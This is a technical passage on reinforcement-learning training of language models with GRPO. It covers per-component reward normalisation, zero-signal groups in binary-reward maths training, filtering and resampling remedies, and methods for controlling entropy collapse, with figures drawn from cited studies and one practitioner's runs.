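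Pan and colleagues also trained a model to design presentation slides, with rewards for the right page shape, little empty space, few overlapping elements and a balanced layout. Adding GDPO-style normalisation raised the share of slides with an acceptable shape from 75% to 85% and reduced overlaps, while empty space and balance got very slightly worse. The average human rating rose from 3.44 to 3.56. But normalisation could not replace careful scoring. They had converted each raw measurement to a score between 0 and 1, treating everything past a certain point as equally good or equally bad. When they removed this conversion and kept the normalisation, overlaps nearly doubled and were worse than before training.

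The loss of distinctions is harder to fix. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image-captioning models trained at Apple, proves that it also occurs with continuous rewards. If the other rollouts in the group stay fixed, GRPO gives a rollout the same advantage for every combination of rewards with the same total. This is no longer true if each component is normalised first, but any method that reduces several rewards to a single advantage must still treat some different combinations alike. Normalisation changes which combinations those are, and so how much of one quality the model may trade for another.

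Hu and colleagues address dominance differently. Their method, CorrGRPO, leaves the sum of the rewards alone and changes only the number GRPO divides it by. It replaces the standard deviation of the total with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between components, counting each component's correlation with itself as 1. In the earlier example where one large-scale reward had a 93% share of the total's variance, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32. This makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large but doesn't change the large reward's share.

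CorrGRPO therefore stops a large component from setting the size of a group's update, but not from setting its direction. Hu and colleagues present this as a strength, because it preserves the weights the designer chose. In their coding experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 36 of 228 test problems after GRPO, 37 after GDPO and 55 after CorrGRPO. Across four benchmarks, CorrGRPO had the highest average at all four model sizes tested, while GDPO's average was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. CorrGRPO doesn't rebalance the components within a group, so any real gain must come from how much each group counts relative to the others. Better balance between components is therefore not the only way to improve training on several rewards.

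### Normalisation changes the weights

Dividing a component by its standard deviation has the same effect as changing its weight:

effective weight = wₖ / σₖ

The standard deviation comes from the current group, so each component's effective weight differs from prompt to prompt and shifts as the policy learns. Per-component normalisation is therefore a form of *automatic reweighting*, which is any rule that changes the effective weights during training without a person deciding to change them.

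Consider a format check on eight rollouts. If four fail, each failure scores −1 after normalisation. If two fail, each scores −1.73, and a single failure scores −2.65. When none fail, the component contributes nothing. The pressure on each failure thus increases as the model approaches perfect formatting, and then vanishes. (With the n − 1 standard deviation, the single failure scores −2.47.)

Reducing the format reward from 1 to 0.01 does not make format count for less, because normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is also 100 times smaller, and the failure still scores −2.65. To reduce format's influence, the designer has to apply a weight after normalisation, as GDPO's formula does.

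The same mechanism magnifies noise. Suppose a grading model scores the tone of eight nearly identical answers between 0.700 and 0.704, and the differences are random. Normalisation gives those differences the same spread as real differences in correctness. Half of the update for that prompt could then come from noise.

Rescaling each reward by its own spread can also help with noise when the noisy reward has the widest range. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in MO-GRPO, four months before GDPO appeared. In their simulation with three noisy rewards, equalising the spreads would cut the noisiest reward's influence from nearly all of the update to about a third at most, which is still a large share for a reward that is almost pure noise.

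When a format reward is almost always at its maximum, normalising each reward separately gives it extra influence on the advantages whenever a rare failure occurs. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) gets this effect backwards. It normalises each reward separately when training models to identify things such as aircraft and flowers, and argues that a format reward which reaches its maximum early comes to dominate the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. The format reward may well dominate the average total, but a high average gives it no extra influence on the advantages.

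When two normalised components have equal weight, each one's covariance share, introduced earlier, is one half in every group where both vary, unless they cancel out exactly. This is true even if one component is mostly noise. Logging each component's raw standard deviation within groups is more useful, because dividing the component's weight by it gives the effective weight. A sudden rise in one component's effective weight is a reason to read the rollouts behind it and check whether the differences in that component's scores are real.

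### Freezing the statistics

A developer can keep the effective weights from drifting by measuring each component's spread once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, did this at Alibaba for a model that answers medical questions. Some of its rewards are pass-or-fail rules, while others are scores from trained models with very different ranges. Before reinforcement learning began, they generated a large set of answers with the starting model and computed the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each reward. They then applied the same conversion throughout training:

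normalised reward = clip((rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ, −5, 5)

The clip sets values below −5 to −5 and values above 5 to 5, so that an extreme score cannot dominate. GRPO then uses the weighted sum of the converted rewards as usual.

With frozen statistics, a component loses influence as its scores converge. If seven of eight answers pass a format check, the single failure no longer gets extra weight for being rare. Xu and colleagues freeze the statistics for a different reason, which is that the policy changes quickly early in training, so continually updated statistics fluctuate and make the objective unstable.

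This approach's weakness is that it depends entirely on the starting model. If that model passes a format check 99% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a failure scores −9.9 before the clip raises it to −5. If the model never passes the check, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Even a sensible value becomes outdated once the policy produces answers unlike those in the original sample.

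Xu and colleagues don't compare frozen statistics with updated ones, so we can't tell from their results how much freezing helped. Freezing clearly wasn't enough by itself. They first combined it with a rule that adjusted the weights to equalise the components' contributions, and several scores swung widely before one collapsed.

### Four failed runs and correlated rewards

Verma tried per-component normalisation in four runs, labelled G1 to G4, and all four failed. Verma attributes the failures to correlation between the components, which are called channels in these runs.

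Correlation is a problem because normalisation equalises components regardless of what they measure. Suppose three components have equal weights and spreads, and two of them always rise and fall together. Those two each have a covariance share of 40% and the third has 20%, so the quality the pair measures has four times the influence of the quality the third measures. Such overlaps are common. For example, the coding reward of Hu and colleagues checks whether a program has valid syntax, compiles, runs and passes its tests, and a program can pass each check only if it has passed the one before.

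GDPO does not remove this kind of double counting. NVIDIA's main experiments used only two or three rewards, so they provide little evidence about rewards with many overlapping parts. Verma's four failures don't contradict NVIDIA's results, because Verma was not trying to replicate them and used a method with a different origin in a different setting. But the failures are a reason to measure the correlations between components before normalising them, and to merge or down-weight components that measure nearly the same thing.

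## Maths training in which most samples teach nothing

A reward that only checks whether an answer is right has no components to become imbalanced, but it is still prone to reward starvation. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and when only two values are possible, every answer in a group can easily get the same one. Nie, Wu and colleagues measured how much training this can waste in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026). They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for 200 steps with four rollouts per problem.

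Of the 800 groups logged in one run, 54.75% had four wrong answers and 14.5% had four right answers, so 69% gave the model no reward signal. Across seven runs with different random seeds, average accuracy on the 1,319 test problems was 28.4%, only 2.9 points above the untrained model's 25.5%.

### The chance of a zero-signal group

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and each rollout is an independent attempt. All G rollouts are right with probability p^G and wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

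P(zero-signal group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate on the problem | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 25% or 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the result unchanged, so a problem the model nearly always solves wastes as many groups as one it almost never solves.

The average success rate across problems can hide this waste. If half the problems have a success rate of 5% and half 95%, the average is 50%, but 81% of groups of four are zero-signal, compared with 12.5% if every problem has a 50% success rate. In the GSM8K run, the untrained model solved about a quarter of the problems. If each had a 25% success rate, only 32% of the groups would be zero-signal. The logged figure was more than twice that, because many problems were much easier or harder for the model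 than the average.

### Replacing the group average with a fixed baseline

Nie and colleagues tested an advantage that doesn't depend on the rest of the group:

A = 2r − 1

The reward r is 0 or 1, so a right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. Training on an all-pass group now makes its answers more likely. Training on an all-fail group makes its answers less likely, which shifts some probability to right ones. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, updates from all-fail groups raise the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. The effect is tiny when the model puts almost no probability on right answers. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, did not improve in 200 steps.

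The comparison method, labelled "group mean" in the table, computes advantages as GRPO does.

| Rollouts per problem | Advantage | Runs | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group mean | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| 4 | 2r − 1 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| 8 | Group mean | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| 8 | 2r − 1 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

With eight rollouts, training with the group mean no longer failed. Even the worst fixed-baseline run still beat the best group-mean run, but the fixed baseline's results varied much more between seeds. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the group mean had the higher average among the eight-rollout models, at 32.3% against 29.3% for the fixed baseline. The three fixed-baseline runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%.

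The results also call for caution because the 69% figure comes from a single run and the eight-rollout experiments used a shorter answer limit, 192 tokens instead of 256. More importantly, the 45-point gap at four rollouts probably overstates the difference in mathematical ability. In a separate test on 200 problems, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer, the untrained model got 81.4% right on the first attempt, the group-mean model 85.3% and the fixed-baseline model 93.2%. The untrained model could evidently do most of the maths already, so much of the gap in the main test may come from the length or format of the answers.

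### Telling mastery from hopelessness

A flat reward curve can mean that the model has mastered its problems, can't solve them, or has mastered some and can't solve the rest. In the earlier example with success rates of 5% and 95%, the average reward of 0.5 looks like a success rate of about 50% on every problem.

Logging all-fail and all-pass groups separately resolves this. TRL's zero-signal fraction combines the two, so a developer has to compute the split from the rollouts. Verma uses the split to decide whether to make the tasks easier or harder. The balance can also change during a run. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of models that operate phone apps, found that after training, low-variance groups clustered most heavily near an average reward of 1. Entropy collapse can increase both counts by making rollouts more alike.

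A high zero-signal fraction doesn't always mean a run has failed. Verma describes one failed run that had zero reward for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. In a later run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, about 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma drafted an order to stop it. But the average reward in the other steps was 0.48, and the model was learning from those. Verma now sets a stopping rule before launch, based on whether the first steps produce any reward and any mixed groups.

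The fraction of zero-signal groups gives some early warning of low final accuracy. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured it over the first 100 of 500 steps in 245 training set-ups and found that it accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy on MATH-500. Part of the correlation may reflect model size, because the set-ups included five model sizes and larger models generally had fewer zero-signal groups and higher accuracy.

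### When only correctness starves

One reward component can starve while the total reward keeps varying. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time and uses the required format half the time, and earns 1 point for each. In groups of eight samples, all eight get the same correctness score 92% of the time, but the same format score less than 1% of the time. Nearly all the learning signal therefore comes from format. The average total reward climbs from about 0.5 to about 1 while accuracy stays near zero, then levels off because format has stopped varying too.

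Verma reports that developers often mistake this pattern for a bug, and recommends gating the format reward on correctness. Gating removes the misleading rise, but if every answer in a group is wrong, the gated format reward is zero for all of them and the group still provides no signal. Training still requires easier problems or a reward that distinguishes between wrong answers.

### Filtering and resampling

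The simplest response to a zero-signal group is to discard it. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with a method called *dynamic sampling*. The trainer generates 16 answers per problem, drops every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more problems until the batch is full. In the ByteDance runs, the share of fully solved problems had kept growing, leaving fewer useful groups in each batch. Dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, the school maths competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain of the five changes tested, but the team added it after the other four, so the result doesn't show how well it works alone.

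Resampling to replace dropped groups requires extra generation. He and colleagues measured 1.8 times as many rollouts, while *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school maths, gives a range of 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. *DAPO* argues that training need not slow down much, because the longest answers usually determine how long a batch takes. Dropping groups without replacing them avoids the extra generation. In three-seed tests by He and colleagues, this raised accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 65.0% to 67.1%, compared with 68.3% for resampling.

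*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling increased the time per step by more than 25% and held back accuracy after about step 75. However, the paper describes dynamic sampling as removing individual answers, sometimes including all the correct ones. *DAPO* removes whole problems, so this setback may not apply to it.

Filtering also changes which problems the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering usually removes very hard and very easy problems, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. With 16 rollouts, a problem with a 1% success rate is kept only 15% of the time.

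*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection, that on hard problems filtering strengthens the push away from wrong answers far more than the push towards right ones. This is true of the average advantages. At a success rate of 5% with four rollouts, a wrong answer has only a 14% chance of being in a mixed group, so discarding the other groups multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers by seven but hardly changes that of right answers. However, filtering doesn't alter the advantages within a mixed group, which still sum to zero, so it is unclear whether this harms learning.

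Averages taken after filtering cover only the surviving problems, so they may not show changes in overall accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 problems, the model always solves 40, never solves 40 and solves the other 20 half the time. Its accuracy is 50%. Later it always solves 60, never solves 20 and still solves the other 20 half the time, so its accuracy is 70%. The average over the surviving problems is about 50% both times, and the zero-signal fraction after filtering is always zero. Developers should therefore record rewards and the all-fail and all-pass counts before filtering, along with the number of problems drawn to fill each batch.

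The choice of filter matters when the reward has several components. *DAPO* uses a length penalty but filters on correctness alone. A filter on the total reward would keep groups of wrong answers that differ only in length.

### Larger groups, partial credit and easier problems

Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures, but doubling the group size doubles the rollouts per problem. The benefit is also small for the hardest problems. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts reduces the share of groups with no signal from 66% to 44% at a success rate of 5%, but only from 92% to 85% at 1%. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes using the extra rollouts on harder problems instead of enlarging every group.

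Partial credit gives wrong answers different scores without extra rollouts. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, trained a DeepSeek model to write programs for planning problems such as scheduling and routing. A correct result scores 1. A program that runs but gives the wrong result scores 0, an infeasible model or missing code scores −0.1, and a basic coding error scores −0.15.

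The untrained model solved 26.9% of 93 hard problems on the first attempt. It solved 25.5% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 34.4% after training that graded the failures. Accuracy rose to 35.9% when the team also excluded answers it couldn't judge fairly, such as those cut off at the length limit.

This scheme is hard to game because no wrong program can score above 0. More generous partial credit is riskier. When Verma trained a search agent with a reward for overlap with the correct answer, the reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

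A *curriculum* instead chooses problems to suit the model's current ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them, up to 256. They then train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeat the process twice.

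Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The sorting takes a lot of compute, since Cai and colleagues repeat it with three random seeds in each round, and an unsolved problem uses all 256 attempts for each seed. The teacher's solutions also make it hard to tell how much the choice of problems contributed.

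### Replay and artificial rewards

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* compared standard GRPO with three remedies for zero-signal groups over 200 updates. All four runs used graded failures.

- *Downsampling* gives a problem two rollouts instead of eight if the model solved it every time on the previous visit. Other problems get the spare rollouts.
- *Replay* replaces one wrong answer in an all-fail group with a stored correct answer to the same problem.
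- *Virtual reward* replaces the group average in an all-fail group with a baseline of 0.1, so that every answer gets a negative advantage.

| Method | Best validation accuracy | Final validation accuracy | Late entropy | Late answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 50.0% | 48.0% | 0.044 | 2,729 tokens |
| Downsampling | 49.2% | 48.9% | 0.057 | 2,129 tokens |
| Replay | 49.7% | 42.7% | 0.058 | 3,118 tokens |
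| Virtual reward | 47.2% | 44.4% | 0.132 | 6,247 tokens |

None of the remedies beat the best score of standard GRPO. Small differences in score mean little, because the same untrained model scored between 33.9% and 40.1% at the start of the four runs. The training logs show that replay raised the model's own success rate on a set of hard training problems from 4.4% to 37.8% late in training, but this gain did not carry over to the validation problems. A developer watching only the training problems would have thought replay was a clear success.

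Virtual reward sped up early learning. After 80 updates, validation accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 45.5% for standard GRPO. Later, entropy rose to three times the standard level and answers became 2.3 times as long. The Shenzhen team attributes this to the constant penalty, which pushes the model away from its failures without giving it a correct answer to move towards. The training formula also spreads each answer's penalty over its tokens, so each token is penalised less in a long failure than in a short one.

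He and colleagues had more success by adding artificial rewards when computing a group's average and standard deviation. This gives all-fail groups negative advantages and all-pass groups positive ones. The method adds these rewards only when the zero-signal fraction exceeds a threshold that adapts during training. With no extra rollouts, a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained this way reached 74.1% on MATH, compared with 65.0% for GRPO. But its accuracy on GSM8K was 69.7%, far below the 86.3% it scored before training. GRPO scored even lower on GSM8K, at 65.3%, so it was a weak baseline.

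In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler artificial reward for all-pass groups. They trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. Their *zero padding* adds zeros to the list of rewards, so every correct answer gets a positive advantage. Adding two zeros to the rewards for eight correct answers gives each answer an advantage of 0.47, and adding eight zeros gives 0.97. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

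| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Zero padding, two zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Zero padding, three zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

On the larger model, zero padding did worse than plain GRPO at every setting tested. It makes all the correct answers more likely by the same amount, without showing the model which are better. Plain GRPO could still learn something from these problems, because a model that solves a problem eight times in a row can still fail it the next time. At a success rate of 95%, about a third of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers.

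The best results came from asking the model to write two wrong solutions for each group. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution, which penalises sound reasoning, did worse than GRPO on both models, so the wrong reasoning seems to matter.

In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for natural mistakes instead. They generate half of each group by choosing each token with equal probability from the model's most likely options, so that the model sometimes takes a worse path. After training on the full MATH training set, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on the 2025 AIME with this method and 26.6% with GRPO. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on fully solved problems only, it beat GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 model but did worse on the larger one, averaging 36.8 against GRPO's 38.7.

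## Five runs of one agent in which entropy collapsed, exploded or held

Zero-signal groups also become more common when entropy collapses. Verma found this while training a Qwen3 agent with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by querying a search engine over several turns. Verma trained five versions, changing the method of controlling entropy each time one failed.

| Version | Method | What happened to entropy |
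|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| v2 and v3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed with a small bonus, exploded with a large one |
| v4 | Raised clipping limit | Collapsed later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov and the raised limit | Settled near 0.73, then drifted towards 0.64 |

The v1 run didn't crash, but the policy settled on its usual phrasings and search queries, the rollouts in each group earned similar rewards, and learning stalled. The next two versions added an *entropy bonus*, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for staying uncertain. A small bonus didn't stop entropy from falling, and a large one led the policy to spread probability over everything, which turned the output into noise. In v4, entropy fell more slowly, which could be mistaken for a solution in a run of a few hundred steps.

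The last version used Clip-Cov, which leaves a few selected tokens out of each update. Entropy swung up and down by shrinking amounts. Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73, but data from step 750 showed that entropy was still drifting down. Between steps 500 and 750, the agent's accuracy nevertheless rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

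Clip-Cov may not be the only reason entropy stayed up. Entropy also stayed up in a comparison run without it, although that run's accuracy zigzagged. Verma drew the entropy curves by interpolating between a few logged points, so their exact shape is uncertain.

### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall to a covariance between how likely a token is and how much training favours it. A language model gives each possible next token v a raw score, its *logit* z(v), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

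π(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

The sum runs over every possible next token u. If an update changes the logits by a small amount Δz, entropy changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. A basic policy-gradient update changes each logit by

Δz(v) = η · π(v) · A(v)

where η is the learning rate and A(v) the token's advantage. When the likely tokens also have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

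Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If the likely token leads to the right answer, the advantages might be 0.5 and −2, which average zero under the policy. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises the likely token's logit by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2. The likely token's probability rises to 0.86, and entropy falls to 0.41. If the unlikely token leads to the right answer, the advantages and logit changes switch sign, so the likely token's probability falls to 0.73 and entropy rises to 0.58.

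Training could therefore raise entropy if the model's unlikely choices kept turning out to be right, but usually its likely choices are right more often. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems, where the model was confident and correct. The fall in entropy also reinforces itself, because a policy with lower entropy samples fewer unlikely tokens and so is less likely to find one that works.

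The derivation assumes that training can change each logit independently, but in a real network all the logits depend on shared parameters. Even so, the formula predicts entropy changes well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared predicted and actual changes between successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The formula got the direction right in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

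### A fitted law and its ceiling

Cui and colleagues also looked at what models gain as entropy falls. They trained 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in test performance. A curve with two coefficients fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H in each run:

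R = −a · exp(H) + b

The coefficient a sets how much accuracy the model gains for a given loss of entropy. Both coefficients depended on the model and the training data, but not on which of three reinforcement learning algorithms the team used. The team fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

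Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the law implies a ceiling on accuracy of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the ceiling is 50%. Accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at an entropy of 0.1, after which the model can gain only two more points, however long it trains. At such low entropies exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the remaining gain is roughly a times H.

The fit doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often lie on a smooth curve, and a model may stop improving because it has learned all it can from its training problems. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data that the policy had not generated.

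The law also fails under the paper's own remedies. A run with KL-Cov, described below, kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did and still scored better, whereas the law with fixed coefficients would predict a lower score. The ceiling therefore applies to training without entropy control, and a developer shouldn't treat it as a limit on what the model can learn.

### Bonuses and clipping limits

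The traditional remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, but its size is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. Verma's conclusion that a fixed bonus has no stable setting is therefore too strong, although a stable setting may not be worth finding. Cui and colleagues also steadied entropy with a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model, but this lowered accuracy.

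Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.01. The bonus looked safe for about 400 steps, but then entropy grew out of control and the answers became much longer. Verma attributes such failures to the bonus staying constant while the pressure on entropy changes during training. An adaptive bonus avoids this mismatch by adjusting its coefficient to keep entropy above a floor. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this method with others.

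The raised clipping limit comes from *DAPO*, which moves the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2% before clipping takes effect. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches either upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens, and those increases raise entropy.

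Xu and colleagues confirmed this by estimating how each clipped token would have affected entropy. Most tokens clipped at the upper limit would have raised it, and most clipped at the lower limit would have reduced it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes to the same conclusion from experiments that switch the limits off.

Raising the limit has no effect under TRL's default of one update per batch, because no token is clipped. Even when raising it prevents entropy collapse, performance may still stall, as *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports. Verma's v4 similarly delayed the problem without solving it.

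### Limiting updates on selected tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on the covariance directly. Both give every token in a batch a score:

cᵢ = (log πᵢ − batch mean of log π) · (Aᵢ − batch mean of A)

Here πᵢ is the probability the policy gave to token i, and Aᵢ is the token's advantage. High scores are very rare. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

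- *Clip-Cov* finds the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random (0.02% of all the tokens in the batch) and drops them from the update.
- *KL-Cov* takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model. It keeps them in the update but adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from the values they had when the policy generated the text.

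In an answer of 5,000 tokens, 0.02% is a single token. Verma used the same Clip-Cov settings for v5.

The formula suggests that many of the selected tokens are unlikely tokens in bad answers, whereas Verma describes them as confident choices that training is reinforcing. The batch mean of log π is roughly −H, and log π cannot exceed zero, so the first factor for a likely token is at most about H. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, so once entropy is below about 0.4, a likely token in a good answer cannot reach a score of 1. An unlikely token in a bad answer can, because both factors are negative and log π has no lower bound. At low entropy, Clip-Cov therefore mostly stops training from making unlikely tokens in bad answers even less likely.

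Yu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In their two GRPO-trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 83% and 92% of the positive covariance in failed answers, but only about 10% in successful ones.

Cui and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5 models. The table gives plain averages over seven maths benchmarks, which differ from the paper's own averages by up to 1.3 points.

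| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with the raised limit | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

Both methods helped the larger model more. On that model, the raised limit improved the score on the 2024 AIME from 21.8% to 35.6% but reduced the score on MATH-500 from 84.2% to 77.2%. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance, and they left open whether an ideal level exists.

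Xu and colleagues control entropy without clipping. Their method, OPEFO, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, with λ chosen so that the two sides cancel:

λ = (D − I) / (D + I)

D is the total expected decrease in entropy and I is the total expected increase. If D is 3 and I is 1, λ is 0.5 and both become 1.5. In practice, the correction λ averaged only 0.001 during training, which corresponds to decreases about 0.2% larger than increases. Imbalances this small evidently add up over hundreds of steps.

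OPEFO averaged 52.4% over six maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 50.7% for Clip-Cov. But GRPO with a single update per batch reached 50.1%, even though its entropy dropped to almost zero. On these figures, Clip-Cov's higher entropy made little difference to its score. The comparison may not show damage late in training, because Xu and colleagues scored each method at its best checkpoint, which they chose using the same benchmarks.

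### Harmless and harmful losses of entropy

Average token entropy can fall because a model has stopped making certain mistakes, because it has settled on one way of wording a solution, or because it no longer uses some valid methods. The first is an improvement and the second is mostly harmless, but the third can leave the model without an alternative when its usual method fails.

Yu and colleagues separate these cases. They begin by splitting the average token entropy between right and wrong answers, where p is the share of right answers:

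H = p · H(right) + (1 − p) · H(wrong)

Wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. The difference was statistically clear in ten of them when the comparison covered only questions with enough right and wrong answers. Average entropy can therefore fall without any narrowing as the model gets more answers right. If entropy stays at 0.2 in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones while accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, the average drops from 0.34 to 0.24.

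To detect the loss of valid methods, Yu and colleagues group correct solutions by strategy, using a model as judge and people to check its groupings. They then compute an effective number of strategies:

N = exp(−Σ q(s) · log q(s))

Here q(s) is the share of valid solutions that use strategy s. Four equally common strategies give N = 4. If one of them grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, N falls to 1.8, even though the model still uses all four.

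They also measure *pass@64*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The table shows MATH-500 results for the models with 7 billion parameters. GTPO and EP-GRPO are two other variants of GRPO. The first column of scores is for a single answer in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training | Single answer | pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
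| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO's entropy fell almost to zero early in training. Its single-answer score is close to GRPO's, so a developer watching only accuracy would see little wrong. But its pass@64 is 3.4 points below GRPO's, and it kept fewer strategies. DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but gained 5.4 points on single answers. That is a good trade for a product that gives each user one answer, but less attractive if the developer plans further training, which needs varied attempts.

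The five trained models rank in the same order on pass@64 and on strategies kept. Each method had one training run, so this is only weak evidence that losing strategies reduces coverage.

High entropy doesn't guarantee coverage either. On the 2024 AIME, Xu and colleagues report a pass@64 of 66.5% for single-update GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, 64.7% for Clip-Cov and 54.9% for the entropy bonus. The test has only 30 problems, so the first two differ by less than one problem, but the bonus did clearly worse. At least one of the bonus figures must be wrong, because its pass@16 is lower than its pass@8, and extra attempts can't reduce the number of problems solved. The bonus's added uncertainty seems to have produced more bad attempts rather than more ways to succeed.

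Clip-Cov does not protect a run from every failure either. Yu and colleagues' 7B Clip-Cov model fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout failed, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to select. Response length and the number of groups in which every rollout failed would show this failure more directly than entropy.

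Variety in an agent's actions requires a different measure, since two differently worded search queries may mean the same thing. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, samples eight actions in each of 54 situations and computes their entropy from their type and screen location. For a search agent, a developer could count the substantially different queries in a group of rollouts. If the training log stores every query, this needs no extra rollouts.

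### Fixed and relative alarms

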